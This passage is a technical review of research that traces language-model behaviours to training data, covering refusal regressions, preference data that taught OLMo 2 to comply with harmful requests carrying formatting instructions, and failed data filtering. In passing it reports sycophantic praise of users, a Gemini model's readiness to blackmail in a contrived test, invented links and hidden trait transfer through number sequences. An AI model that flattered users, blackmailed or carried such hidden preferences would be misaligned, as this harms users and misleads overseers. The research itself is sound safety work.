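If training raises the second output by 0.5, the coefficient rises by (2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.2. If training instead raises the second activation by 0.5, the formula predicts a change of −(2 × 0.5 × 1)/5 = −0.2. An exact refit gives a change of about −0.17, because the coefficient is not linear in the activations. If both rise by 0.5, the two effects cancel and the coefficient stays at 1.

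| Change on the second prompt | Effect on the feature's activation | Effect on the coefficient, to first order |
|---|---|---|
| Output + 0.5 | None | +0.2 |
| Activation + 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Both + 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The coefficient measures how the feature relates to the output, not how much of the concept is present. If the feature detects violence, for example, Concept Influence with this feature as its target would give a positive score to a training pair that makes the model represent violence more strongly. Here, the same pair lowers the coefficient unless refusal also rises. Both results are correct, but changes in a coefficient are not a substitute for a concept score when looking for data that taught a concept.

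When the coefficient w is negative, it can rise without the model becoming more likely to refuse, although Habibi and colleagues describe an upward change as a push towards refusal. For example, if the outputs are −2 and −4, w is −2, and raising the second activation by 0.5 changes w by +0.4. The model is no more likely to refuse than before. It only represents the feature more strongly, so the regression fits the same outputs with a less negative coefficient.

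Measuring changes in a feature's activations separately from changes in the refusal log-probability helps explain shifts in the feature's coefficient. For a feature that responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, both kinds of training pair changed the activations by about the same amount, but pairs with refusals of harmful requests raised the refusal log-probability more. The larger coefficient shift from these pairs therefore came mainly from the increase in refusal log-probability.

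The researchers also found that single pairs changed the coefficients of seemingly unrelated features. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog shifted a feature for violent scenes unusually far towards refusal. It also shifted the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and one for copyright requests towards compliance. The researchers call this cross-feature interference and attribute it to weights that different behaviours share. Some of it may come from the regression, because features that occur together share credit through U⁻¹, and a general rise in refusal changes many features' coefficients at once, whatever the pair was about.

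Habibi and colleagues compute an overall score by multiplying each coefficient's change by the coefficient and adding up the results. A positive score means that the coefficients moved further in their present directions, which does not necessarily mean more refusal. In the example with w = −2, raising both outputs by 0.5 changes the coefficient by +0.3, so the score is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 even though refusal became more likely on both prompts.

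### How well the regression describes refusal

An attribution to the regression's coefficients is useful only if the regression captures how the model behaves. Habibi and colleagues tested whether the regression could predict refusals on prompts that were not used to fit it.

| Evaluation prompts | Regression accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5,326 harmful prompts | 67.3% | 62.6% |
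| 3,986 harmful prompts, half refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| 5,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The regression improves on guessing most clearly on the balanced set of harmful prompts, where guessing is right half the time. On the mixed set, it barely improves on guessing. In the larger collection from which the mixed set came, the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones, so predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and no refusal for every harmless one would be right about 81% of the time. The regression does worse than this simple rule, even though its 75 features were chosen for distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts.

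Part of the trouble may be that the regression has no intercept, the constant that sets its prediction when no feature is active. Its cut-off between refusal and compliance lies around −28, so the features have to supply this large negative offset. If a feature had an activation of 1 on every prompt and the output were always −28, its coefficient would be −28, even though the feature wouldn't help predict which prompts the model refuses. Most of the 75 coefficients are negative, including many for features that detect harmful content. The researchers take some of these to mean that the model fails to refuse certain kinds of request. A negative coefficient alone doesn't establish this, but they have separate evidence for the feature on religious and ethnic groups, since the refusal rate falls as its activation rises.

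The reported values of the output variable are also hard to reconcile. The researchers explain the low cut-off by saying that "I can't" has a low log-probability even when the model refuses. But a log-probability of −28 means a chance of less than one in a trillion, and in their retraining test they report that the same model gives the phrase an average probability of 63% on harmful prompts.

One feature responds both to requests for conspiracy theories and fabricated history, such as Holocaust denial, and to harmless requests to extract subject lines from office emails. Its single regression coefficient cannot distinguish the two. Habibi and colleagues say the coefficient is negative because the model complies with the email requests. But it is nearly the same when the regression is fitted only to harmful prompts (−1.90) as when harmless prompts are included (−1.85), so the email requests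 do not seem to explain it.

A regression, like a probe, can be accurate even if it relies on features that do not affect the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which two quantities in the model always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first fits perfectly, but changing the first alone would not change the output.

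They tested for the problem on four pairs of a language model and an SAE, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They set one feature at a time to zero and checked whether the answer's probability moved in the predicted direction. Among features with some effect, predictions from regression coefficients had the right sign in 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions from the model's gradient. The regression figure is low partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong and the regressions used only the last token. But the coefficients were also far too large, typically more than 20 times the gradient's estimate. Each regression used one feature, unlike the 75-feature model of refusal, but the theoretical argument covers both. Evidence that a training pair shifts a coefficient is therefore not enough to show that the pair changes what the feature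 does in the model.

### Retraining without the flagged pairs

Habibi and colleagues also tried to improve the training data with two filters. The first used the overall scores to remove 86 pairs whose effect seemed to contradict their label. For the second, two of the researchers read refusal pairs with unexpected scores and looked at the features each pair had influenced most. They removed a pair if none of those features both matched its content and moved in the right direction, which excluded 34 of the 48 pairs they reviewed.

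They fine-tuned the model on each version of the data and used an LLM judge to grade the first 30 tokens of the model's answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below follow from their reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Training data | Refusal pairs / helpful pairs | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
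| All pairs | 100 / 100 | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Without the 86 pairs flagged by score | 53 / 61 | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Without the 34 pairs chosen by the researchers | 66 / 100 | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Training on the pairs the researchers selected raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over training on all the pairs, or nine more correct answers out of 200. Almost all of the gain came from fewer needless refusals. The original model was still more accurate on this test than any of the fine-tuned ones, although it refused fewer harmful requests. A second measure was the average probability a model assigned to the correct choice between refusing and complying, over 5,000 prompts. On this measure, the same selection gained 2.4 points, and the fine-tuned models beat the original.

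A simpler explanation for the gain is that the smaller training sets had a lower proportion of refusals. Refusals made up 50% of the full set, 46% after the automatic filter and 40% after the researchers' selection, while the number of harmless prompts refused fell from 38 to 36 to 28. A model that trains on fewer refusals will probably refuse less, whichever ones are removed. The smaller sets also meant fewer training steps. Habibi and colleagues note that they used one random seed, that the prompts used for selection and evaluation came from overlapping pools, and that they did not test random removal.

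## Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to its preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) studies a harmful behaviour that appeared by accident in a released model, OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whereas most of the retraining tests so far used data that researchers had made harmful on purpose. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the model's preference data by comparing activations, then retrained the model on edited versions of the data. Removing 8% of the data cut the behaviour by 63%, which is good evidence that the ranking found data that contributed to it. The evidence that the ranking works better than having a language model read the same data is more mixed.

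### A failure that depends on formatting

Preference training gives the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Ai2 used, adjusts the model's parameters to make accepted responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

Ai2 released versions of OLMo 2 from just before and just after this stage. Both generally refuse a plain harmful request. If the request includes a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, the earlier model still refuses but the later one often complies. For one such request, the later model complied in 95% of its responses and the earlier one in none. Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and built their test set from 120 of its prompts that had this form. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt and used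 GPT-5-mini to judge them. Compliance rose even more in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7B model's average score on Ai2's own safety tests fell only from 94.6 to 93.7 during preference training. Over the same stage, its score rose from 74.6 to 82.6 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 66.9 to 73.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following.

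The way Ai2 made the pairs suggests a cause. A pool of 20 language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Ai2 accepted the response with the highest average rating and drew the rejected one at random from the rest. GPT-4o did not rate safety, so a response that carried out a harmful request and kept to the word limit could easily outscore a refusal.

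### Comparing two differences

Xiao and Aranguri first needed prompts that isolated the behaviour. They had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, and to each request they added one to three formatting instructions from a list of 12. They sampled responses from both versions of OLMo 2, with and without the instructions, and had GPT-5-mini score them for toxicity. They kept only the 150 prompts for which the later model produced toxic responses with the instructions and the other three combinations of model and prompt all scored zero.

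For each of these prompts, they ran both models' responses through the earlier model and averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens. Write a(x, y) for this average, given prompt x and response y. The behaviour vector is

b = average over the 150 prompts of [a(x, later model's response) − a(x, earlier model's response)]

The later model contributes only the text of its responses, since all the activations come from the earlier one. Each training pair i gets a vector of the same kind:

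dᵢ = a(xᵢ, accepted response) − a(xᵢ, rejected response)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

scoreᵢ = (b · dᵢ) / (|b| |dᵢ|)

Xiao and Aranguri call b a probe, but it is a difference of means rather than a trained classifier. The score closely resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own response.

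Dividing by the length of dᵢ can change the ranking. Suppose b is (1, 0). A pair with nearly identical responses might have the difference (0.1, 0), and a pair with very different responses might have (3, 4). The dot products are 0.1 and 3, so projection ranks the second pair first. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, which reverses the order. Cosine similarity therefore gives the highest scores to pairs that differ only in the behaviour, even if they differ very little.

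In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Requests near the top often had detailed instructions about tone and format. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response was the refusal, and one of these refused a harmless request for a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The vector seems to track compliance versus refusal in general, not just compliance with harmful requests.

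### Why the score is not a gradient estimate

DPO also works with a difference between the accepted and rejected responses, but it is a difference of parameter gradients. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives, a training step on one pair moves the parameters in proportion to

w · [∇log p(accepted | x; θ) − ∇log p(rejected | x; θ)]

The weight w starts at 0.5 for every pair. It shrinks as the model comes to favour the accepted response more than it did at the start of training, and can fall to 0.05 or lower. To estimate a pair's influence on a behaviour, one would take the dot product of this step with the gradient of a measure of the behaviour, usually after adjusting for the Hessian.

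The cosine score contains neither gradient. It measures whether the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the later model's responses differ from the earlier model's. A high score makes the pair a plausible cause, but it does not measure how far training on the pair would move the parameters, or whether the change would carry over to other prompts. The score also does not account for redundancy. If a thousand pairs train the model toward almost the same change, w will have shrunk by the time training reaches the last of them, yet all thousand receive similar scores.

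Xiao and Aranguri checked that the vector could produce the behaviour, and not only detect compliance in a text, by adding it to the earlier model's activations at each layer from 16 to 26. Layers 19 and 20 worked best. Steering at layer 20 made the model comply with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its responses to requests without one.

It is surprising that the effect depends on the formatting instruction, because both responses in each difference follow the same prompt, so most of the prompt's contribution should cancel. Perhaps the instruction already brings the model closer to complying, and the vector supplies the rest. Steering tests only the vector, and a vector that causes compliance when added to the activations could still rank the training data poorly, so the ranking needs its own test.

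### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

For that test, Xiao and Aranguri edited the set of 378,000 preference pairs and repeated DPO from the earlier model. They compared the results with a model retrained on the unedited data and with models retrained after random removals. The size of their set is closer to the 377,700 prompts that Walsh and colleagues list for the 13B model than to the 366,700 listed for the 7B model. If Xiao and Aranguri used the 13B set, their data was not exactly what the released 7B model was trained on. Their comparisons would still hold, because they also retrained the baseline on their set.

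| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful response rate | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change on GSM8K; slightly more needless refusals |
| Swap accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Small drop on GSM8K; slightly more needless refusals |
| Drop every pair involving any of four source models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

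The reductions are relative to the model retrained on unedited data. For example, a 63% reduction would lower a harmful response rate from 40% to about 15%.

The first result is the most informative because the ranking carried over to requests from another source. The test prompts came from real users, while those used to build the vector came from Grok 4. However, the test prompts were not fully held out, because Xiao and Aranguri chose the layer by steering on the same 120 prompts. They also tried other formatting instructions, two at a time, and found similar trends, though on only ten prompts.

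Xiao and Aranguri take the larger effect of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. But swapping should have a larger effect than removal even if the labels were right. Removing a pair takes away its push towards compliance, while swapping the responses replaces it with a push towards refusal. If the effects were additive, swapping would change the behaviour twice as much as removal. The pairs themselves are better evidence of a labelling problem, because compliance with a harmful request was often preferred to a refusal. Even these labels may be correct by the rubric Ai2 gave to GPT-4o, which left out something the developers presumably cared about.

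To choose which source models to drop, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's accepted responses fell among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. Each of the four rankings they used gave a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of their method that compares a training pair with each of the 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity. A pair can then score well by closely matching one instance of the behaviour, even if it is unlike the average.

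Dropping source models is also a much larger intervention than removing 30,000 pairs, so the 84% figure is not comparable with the 63%. If all 20 models appeared equally often, the chance that a pair involved at least one of the four dropped models would be 1 − (16/20) × (15/19), or about 37%, and the researchers would have dropped about 139,000 pairs. Dropping four models at random would be a fairer control. The result is still useful in practice, because a developer can exclude a source model before generating any data.

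The slight rise in needless refusals fits the earlier observation about the vector. If the vector tracks compliance in general, the top-ranked pairs will include some that taught the model to accept harmless requests that sound harmful. Removing those pairs makes the model more cautious about harmless requests as well.

### The judge and gradient baselines

Xiao and Aranguri compared their ranking with two others. For the first, they had GPT-5-mini score both responses in every pair for toxicity, then ranked the pairs by the difference in scores. Asking GPT-5-mini to consider instruction-following as well did not help. The second ranking used LESS, a gradient method that Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 for selecting fine-tuning data. Xiao and Aranguri adapted it to DPO by training LoRA matrices on a random 5% of the pairs and comparing each pair's gradient with gradients from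 150 examples of the harmful behaviour. They built these examples from the same prompts as the behaviour vector.

| Ranking method | What it compares | Reported cost for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour vector | Differences between activations | About $30 (12 GPU-hours) |
| LESS | Gradients of the DPO loss | About $320 (128 GPU-hours) |
| LLM judge | Toxicity of the two responses | $500 |

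Removing 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses the most when the pairs were chosen using the behaviour vector. The judge and LESS both worked better than the vector at 3,000 pairs, the smallest removal size, so a developer who wants to delete as little as possible might prefer one of those two methods.

The judge may fall behind later because there are no more toxic pairs to find. When neither response is toxic, the difference in toxicity is close to zero, so beyond a certain point the judge's ranking is nearly arbitrary. The behaviour vector can still separate pairs in which one response is harmless and the other is a refusal, and such pairs may also teach the model to comply.

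The comparison with LESS does not isolate the value of a concept target, because the two methods differ in both what they measure and how they estimate it. Running Concept Influence with b as its direction would have helped to separate these differences. LESS also took its gradients from a small substitute training run, which may have weakened it. Its lack of a full Hessian may matter less, since Paulo and colleagues found that ranking by the cosine similarity of gradients did only slightly worse than EK-FAC on their bad-advice data.

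Xiao and Aranguri say their method costs a tenth as much as the alternatives "once the probe is trained", which excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, they sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without formatting instructions, from two models. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million responses. The judge baseline cost $500 for only 756,000 responses. At the same price per response, scoring the search responses would have cost about $2,100, excluding the computing time to generate them.

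For a single behaviour, then, the judge may well have required the fewest resources overall. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it would need the search too. The behaviour vector's advantage should grow with the number of behaviours traced, because the developer can store and reuse the training pairs' vectors. A less exhaustive search for prompts would presumably have been enough.

### Looking for behaviours that no one has named

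This method requires someone to have already noticed the behaviour. To look for unknown behaviours, Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and computed a separate behaviour vector for each. They then made a table of the cosine similarities between these vectors and the vectors of randomly chosen training pairs, with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. They reordered the rows and columns with Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the groups whose union adds the least variation, so that similar prompts and similar pairs ended up next to each other.

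Blocks in the reordered table correspond to things the model learned. One block contained changes in formatting, and another contained wordier greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the earlier model refused and the later one carried out. In one of these two, the training pairs taught the model to comply. In the other, the accepted responses were refusals, so the pairs should have taught it to refuse. The dataset evidently contained training towards both behaviours, and the training to comply had the stronger effect on these prompts.

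Xiao and Aranguri say they do not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the original behaviour. Only some of the harmful requests in these blocks had a formatting instruction, so a reader would probably have concluded that the model had become more compliant in general, and could easily have missed the instruction's role. They suggest that automated descriptions of the clusters could help. The method also needs the later model's responses, so it can find a problem only after training.

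*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later study co-authored by Aranguri, tries to predict the changes before training. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a newer Ai2 dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the dictionary features active in each response and grouped features that tend to occur together. They also grouped the training pairs by the features present in either response, ignoring which one was accepted. Within each group of pairs, they measured whether a feature group was more common in accepted than in rejected responses, and compared the result with the rest of the dataset. This comparison removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as accepted responses being longer.

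These measurements predicted how much each group of features changed during preference training, with an R² of 0.9 (1 is perfect prediction). A second version, which predicted changes on particular kinds of prompt, reached 0.58. The prediction and the outcome use the same dictionary features, and the test prompts came from Dolci, so these figures do not directly measure behaviour. But the method also pointed to pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and standard safety benchmarks confirmed that the trained model refused fewer such requests. One example in Ai2 (2026) is a request for dangerous instructions as part of a story.

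The method also found changes that ordinary evaluations would probably miss. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that general tests of sycophancy showed almost no change after training on Dolci, but that the model had begun to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics.

Such a change is easier to find than to prevent. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of refusals with filtering and with reward shaping, which subtracts a multiple of a concept score from the reward during training. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing needless ones. The researchers explain that filtering can only remove what the model would have learned from the data, while a larger multiple of the concept score can push the model further than the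 data would. Swapping labels in OLMo 2's preference data had a similar advantage over removing examples.

For four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, including the praise for physics questions, even the best intervention only partly reduced the behaviour on average. The reduction was statistically significant only for invented web links in answers about sensitive topics. Refusal may be unusually easy to trace and filter. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested a variant of Xiao and Aranguri's method and several others on OLMo 3 7B, and found that filtering clearly changed only refusal out of seven behaviours.

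## When removing the flagged data changes little

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven ordinary habits of a chat model to its fine-tuning data. They ranked the data with a probe, a comparison of activations, EK-FAC and an LLM judge. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, removing the top-ranked examples generally did no better than removing random ones. There may have been no small set of responsible examples, the rankings may have missed the examples that mattered, or the model may have had the habits before fine-tuning. The last explanation has the best support for most of the habits, but it does not fit all of them.

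### Seven habits and four rankings

The researchers started with the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint from the end of mid-training, a 100-billion-token stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on mathematics, code, instruction-following and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 uses to teach the model to reason before it answers.

They chose seven behaviours that seemed to increase with fine-tuning: using bold and other structured formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning politically liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to 100 questions.

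After this short training, only 49% of the model's responses passed a test for usable assistant answers, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for Ai2's released model. A change in one habit can therefore reflect a change in how well the model answers in general. For example, removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks appeared to work, but the retrained model had barely learned to respond as an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours too.

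To build the probe for each behaviour, Rosser and Lee had the larger OLMo 3 32B write responses that strongly showed the behaviour and others that strongly lacked it. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations, which gave a weight vector w. The score of a training document x is

s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ), where ŵ = w/|w|

Here h(x) is the average activation over the document, and μ is the average of h over the training documents. Subtracting μ shifts every score by the same amount, and dividing by |w| rescales them equally, so the ranking is the same as for w · h(x). This is the vector filter with a probe's weights as the concept direction.

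The activation method runs each document through the model before and after fine-tuning:

s(x) = v̂ · [h_after(x) − h_before(x)]

The direction v is the average of the same difference over prompts that elicit the behaviour, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. In the Goodfire OLMo 2 study that inspired this method, Xiao and Aranguri compared two responses inside one model. This method compares one text across two models, so the shift in a document's activation results from training on all 25,000 examples, and a document can score high without having contributed to the shift. v also includes any change that fine-tuning made to the model's activations on texts in general.

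EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on the model's responses to a set of target queries. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every document from −5 to 5.

### Removing, restricting and editing the data

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of each ranking, about 2,500 examples, and retrained from the mid-trained model. Excluding the failed ethical-frameworks run, refusal was the only behaviour that fell more than it did after random removal. Removing 25% did not significantly outperform random removal. For both-sides framing, they kept removing data in the judge's order, and the behaviour declined about as much as it did under random removal.

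The result for feelings is especially surprising. Only about 50 training examples (0.2%) contain "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing 2,500 examples did not change how often the model said "your feelings are valid", whichever method chose them. Deleting the 50 with a text search would have been a useful extra test, because it would have guaranteed that none remained.

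Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still increased every behaviour except refusal, though bold formatting and emotional validation were less prominent. Coding problems presumably contain very little politics, so they are very unlikely to have taught a liberal lean by example.

The researchers also stripped the markers for bold text from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. A commenter on the post disputed this result after attempting a quick replication. The commenter understood the original experiment to have edited only coding data, and found that editing the right data did reduce bold text. In the replication, the model already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the post. The commenter acknowledged that the replication used different questions and may contain errors. If the higher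 figure is closer to the truth, the model's use of bold came mostly from before fine-tuning, so any filter had less to remove.

Refusal, by contrast, did not increase at all with coding data alone. When Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal, it returned, and was higher than in the model trained without the top 10%. Removing these examples weakens refusal and adding them produces it, and together these results are much stronger evidence that the examples cause refusal than either is alone.

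### A control with known culprits

To check that the methods could work, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 benign conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method used to remove 6,000 examples | Risky-finance examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 18.72% |
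| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC found 191 more of the flawed examples than the activation method, yet removing the data it flagged left about twice as much misalignment. Paulo and colleagues likewise found, on a mix of good and bad advice, that identifying the bad advice more accurately doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour more. This can happen because some flawed examples affect the model more than others. In the same study, training on the least influential fifth of the bad advice lowered the rate of bad advice, even within the same domain, from about 95% to just under 80%. The examples EK-FAC missed may have been mainly influential ones, while those the activation method missed may have had mostly little effect.

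Chance may also play a part. The misalignment rates come from at most 800 answers per model, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for random removal and EK-FAC. The 1.8-point gap between those two is small enough to be sampling error. The six-point gap between EK-FAC and the activation method is too large for that, but retraining with another random seed could shift either rate. Paulo and colleagues averaged over 12 runs for this reason, whereas Rosser and Lee report one rate per method, without error bars.

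A null result deserves more weight if the method did well in the control. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even with 6,000 responsible examples to find, so its failure on the seven behaviours is weak evidence about whether such examples exist. The probe and the judge did well, which makes their failures more informative. But the control was an easy test. Half the data was flawed, and all of that half concerned finance while the benign half came from general conversations, so a method could succeed partly by recognising the topic. Doing well on it doesn't show that a method could find 50 documents among 25,000. The refusal result is a better control because the responsible examples were part of the ordinary fine-tuning data.

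### Taught by all the data, or already present

Rosser and Lee propose two explanations for the other behaviours. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak effects spread over nearly all the examples. Or the mid-trained model may already have them as part of an assistant persona, a set of traits that go together, and almost any assistant-like training may bring that persona out. They favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours. Mid-training already included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that Ai2 reused in the fine-tuning data.

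They tested this by helping the mid-trained model act as an assistant without training it further. In one version they started its reasoning with "Okay", and in another they counted only the usable assistant answers. These adjustments closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model for some behaviours, but left a sizeable gap for bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on code. The second version relies on few answers, because only 4 to 30 of the mid-trained model's 100 responses per behaviour were usable.

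In a further test, the researchers took responses from Ai2's released model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had both models continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours, except refusal and validating feelings, so they conclude that fine-tuning taught those two.

The elicitation account therefore explains why filtering failed for the liberal lean and both-sides framing, but not why it failed for validating feelings. One commenter pointed out that mid-training data now closely resembles fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee had also started from the model before mid-training and fine-tuned it for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings when 10% of the data was removed. This fits a habit learned partly in mid-training and partly in fine-tuning. However, the models that scored lower on the behaviours were often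 also worse assistants.

Evidence from other models makes a strong version of the elicitation account unlikely. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) studied traits of Gemini 3 Flash, including disbelief that the year is 2026 and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but were largely absent when the responses came from OLMo's dataset. The base model and the prompts were the same, so the responses must have caused the difference. The responses may still have worked by selecting one of several personas that the base model had already learned.

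In a second experiment in that study, about 7% of the prompts led to a response that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with OLMo's removed the disbelief about the year, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the responses to the 5% of prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The remaining Gemini responses were evidently enough to produce both traits. But replacement is a stronger intervention than removal, as was swapping preference labels in the OLMo 2 study.

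Google DeepMind concludes that attribution based on removal is poorly suited to cases where any large enough subset of the data produces the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of their bad advice, about 300 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Each example helped cause the behaviour, in the sense that enough of them together produced it, but removing a random 20% hardly changed the result.

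Data on the model's values gives some support to both explanations. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) followed the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B through its training stages. At each stage it ranked 265 values, such as playfulness or privacy-related concerns, by which value in a pair the model's answers favoured. The ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and preference training, and less during the reasoning stage from which Rosser and Lee took their data. Some of the behaviours Rosser and Lee studied may therefore have changed little in the stage whose data they tried to filter. The study also found that activations from 1% of a dataset predicted value changes about as well as activations from all of it, which suggests that the relevant signal was spread widely. The predictions were only moderately accurate, however, and a general tendency to refuse accounted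 for much of their accuracy.

The same work notes that every behaviour has a highest-scoring training example, even when no example matters much. A plausible text at the top of a ranking is therefore weak evidence that a few examples caused the behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) found that fine-tuning the pretrained Gemini models on example responses reproduced most of the safety-related behaviour of the production models. Later reinforcement learning seems to have added little. But the comparison does not show whether fine-tuning taught the models this behaviour or elicited what they had already learned in pretraining.

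### Effects spread over examples but not over tokens

An effect can also be spread over many documents while depending on only a few tokens in each. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) studied models that acquire a preference for an animal by training on number sequences written by another model with that preference. The researchers had discarded any text that mentioned the animal, so a judge reading the data would find nothing to flag.

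They ranked either whole sequences or single tokens, trained separate models on the top and bottom tenths, and compared how often each model named the animal. For OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole sequences made no clear difference except when the animal was a dog. Ranking tokens worked better. With EK-FAC, the gap between the top and bottom tenths was 0.25 to 1.3 times the effect of training on the full dataset across all three models. For one Qwen model and the dog preference, training on the top tenth of the tokens had as much effect as training on all of them.

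Rosser and Lee removed whole documents, so their results don't show whether masking individual tokens would have worked. Number sequences are a special case, and a habit such as presenting both sides may not depend on a few tokens.

One commenter combined the two main explanations, suggesting that cues that select a persona may be scattered through the text in ways people cannot interpret. The commenter had seen a hidden preference for Catholicism survive the removal of every suspicious-looking example. One of the researchers replied that an expert on Catholicism might still find a slight slant in each document. Under either account, removing a tenth of the documents would leave most cues in place. Another commenter thought the post's title was too sweeping, and the researchers agreed that the findings do not apply to filtering pretraining data.

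### The untested combination

Concept Influence measures gradient influence on a probe score, which none of the four methods does. Kowal and colleagues found it more reliable than vector filter when the data did not resemble the behaviour. That condition also holds here if a coding example can make a model more likely to validate feelings.

A better ranking would not help much if the model already had the habit, or if any large subset of the data could bring it out. It could help if the rankings missed important examples. Validating feelings would be the best behaviour to test this on, since fine-tuning appears to have taught it and filtering still failed. A version of Concept Influence applied to individual tokens would also test for sparse cues.

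### When a judge beats a probe

The judge worked better than the probe in the finance control, but on OLMo 2 the judge worked better than the behaviour vector only when the researchers removed few pairs.

| Data | What the judge scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half risky finance, half benign (Rosser and Lee) | Signs that a document could reinforce the behaviour | Judge beat probe |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data, refusal (Rosser and Lee) | Signs that a document could reinforce refusal | Judge and probe were the two best methods |
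| OLMo 2 preference pairs, 3,000 removed (Goodfire) | Difference in toxicity | Judge beat behaviour vector |
| OLMo 2 preference pairs, 30,000 removed (Goodfire) | Difference in toxicity | Behaviour vector beat judge |
| Bad advice only (Paulo and colleagues) | Wrongness, potential harm, overconfidence and other qualities | EK-FAC beat judge; no probe tested |

In the finance control, an example's harm was visible in its text, and the number of examples to remove equaled the number of harmful ones, so the judge only had to sort the data into two groups. With the OLMo 2 pairs, the judge probably ran out of toxic responses long before reaching 30,000. Sorting good from bad doesn't help when all the advice in the data is bad. Paulo and colleagues found that influence correlated only moderately with how wrong or overconfident the advice was, and choosing examples by such qualities changed the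 model less than choosing them by influence.

They also found that the most influential examples differed between models. Influence rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while rankings from different models often correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6, and sometimes negatively. A judge that reads only the text ranks the examples the same way whichever model trains on them, so it cannot capture these differences. A probe or an influence function at least has access to the model's own representation of the data.

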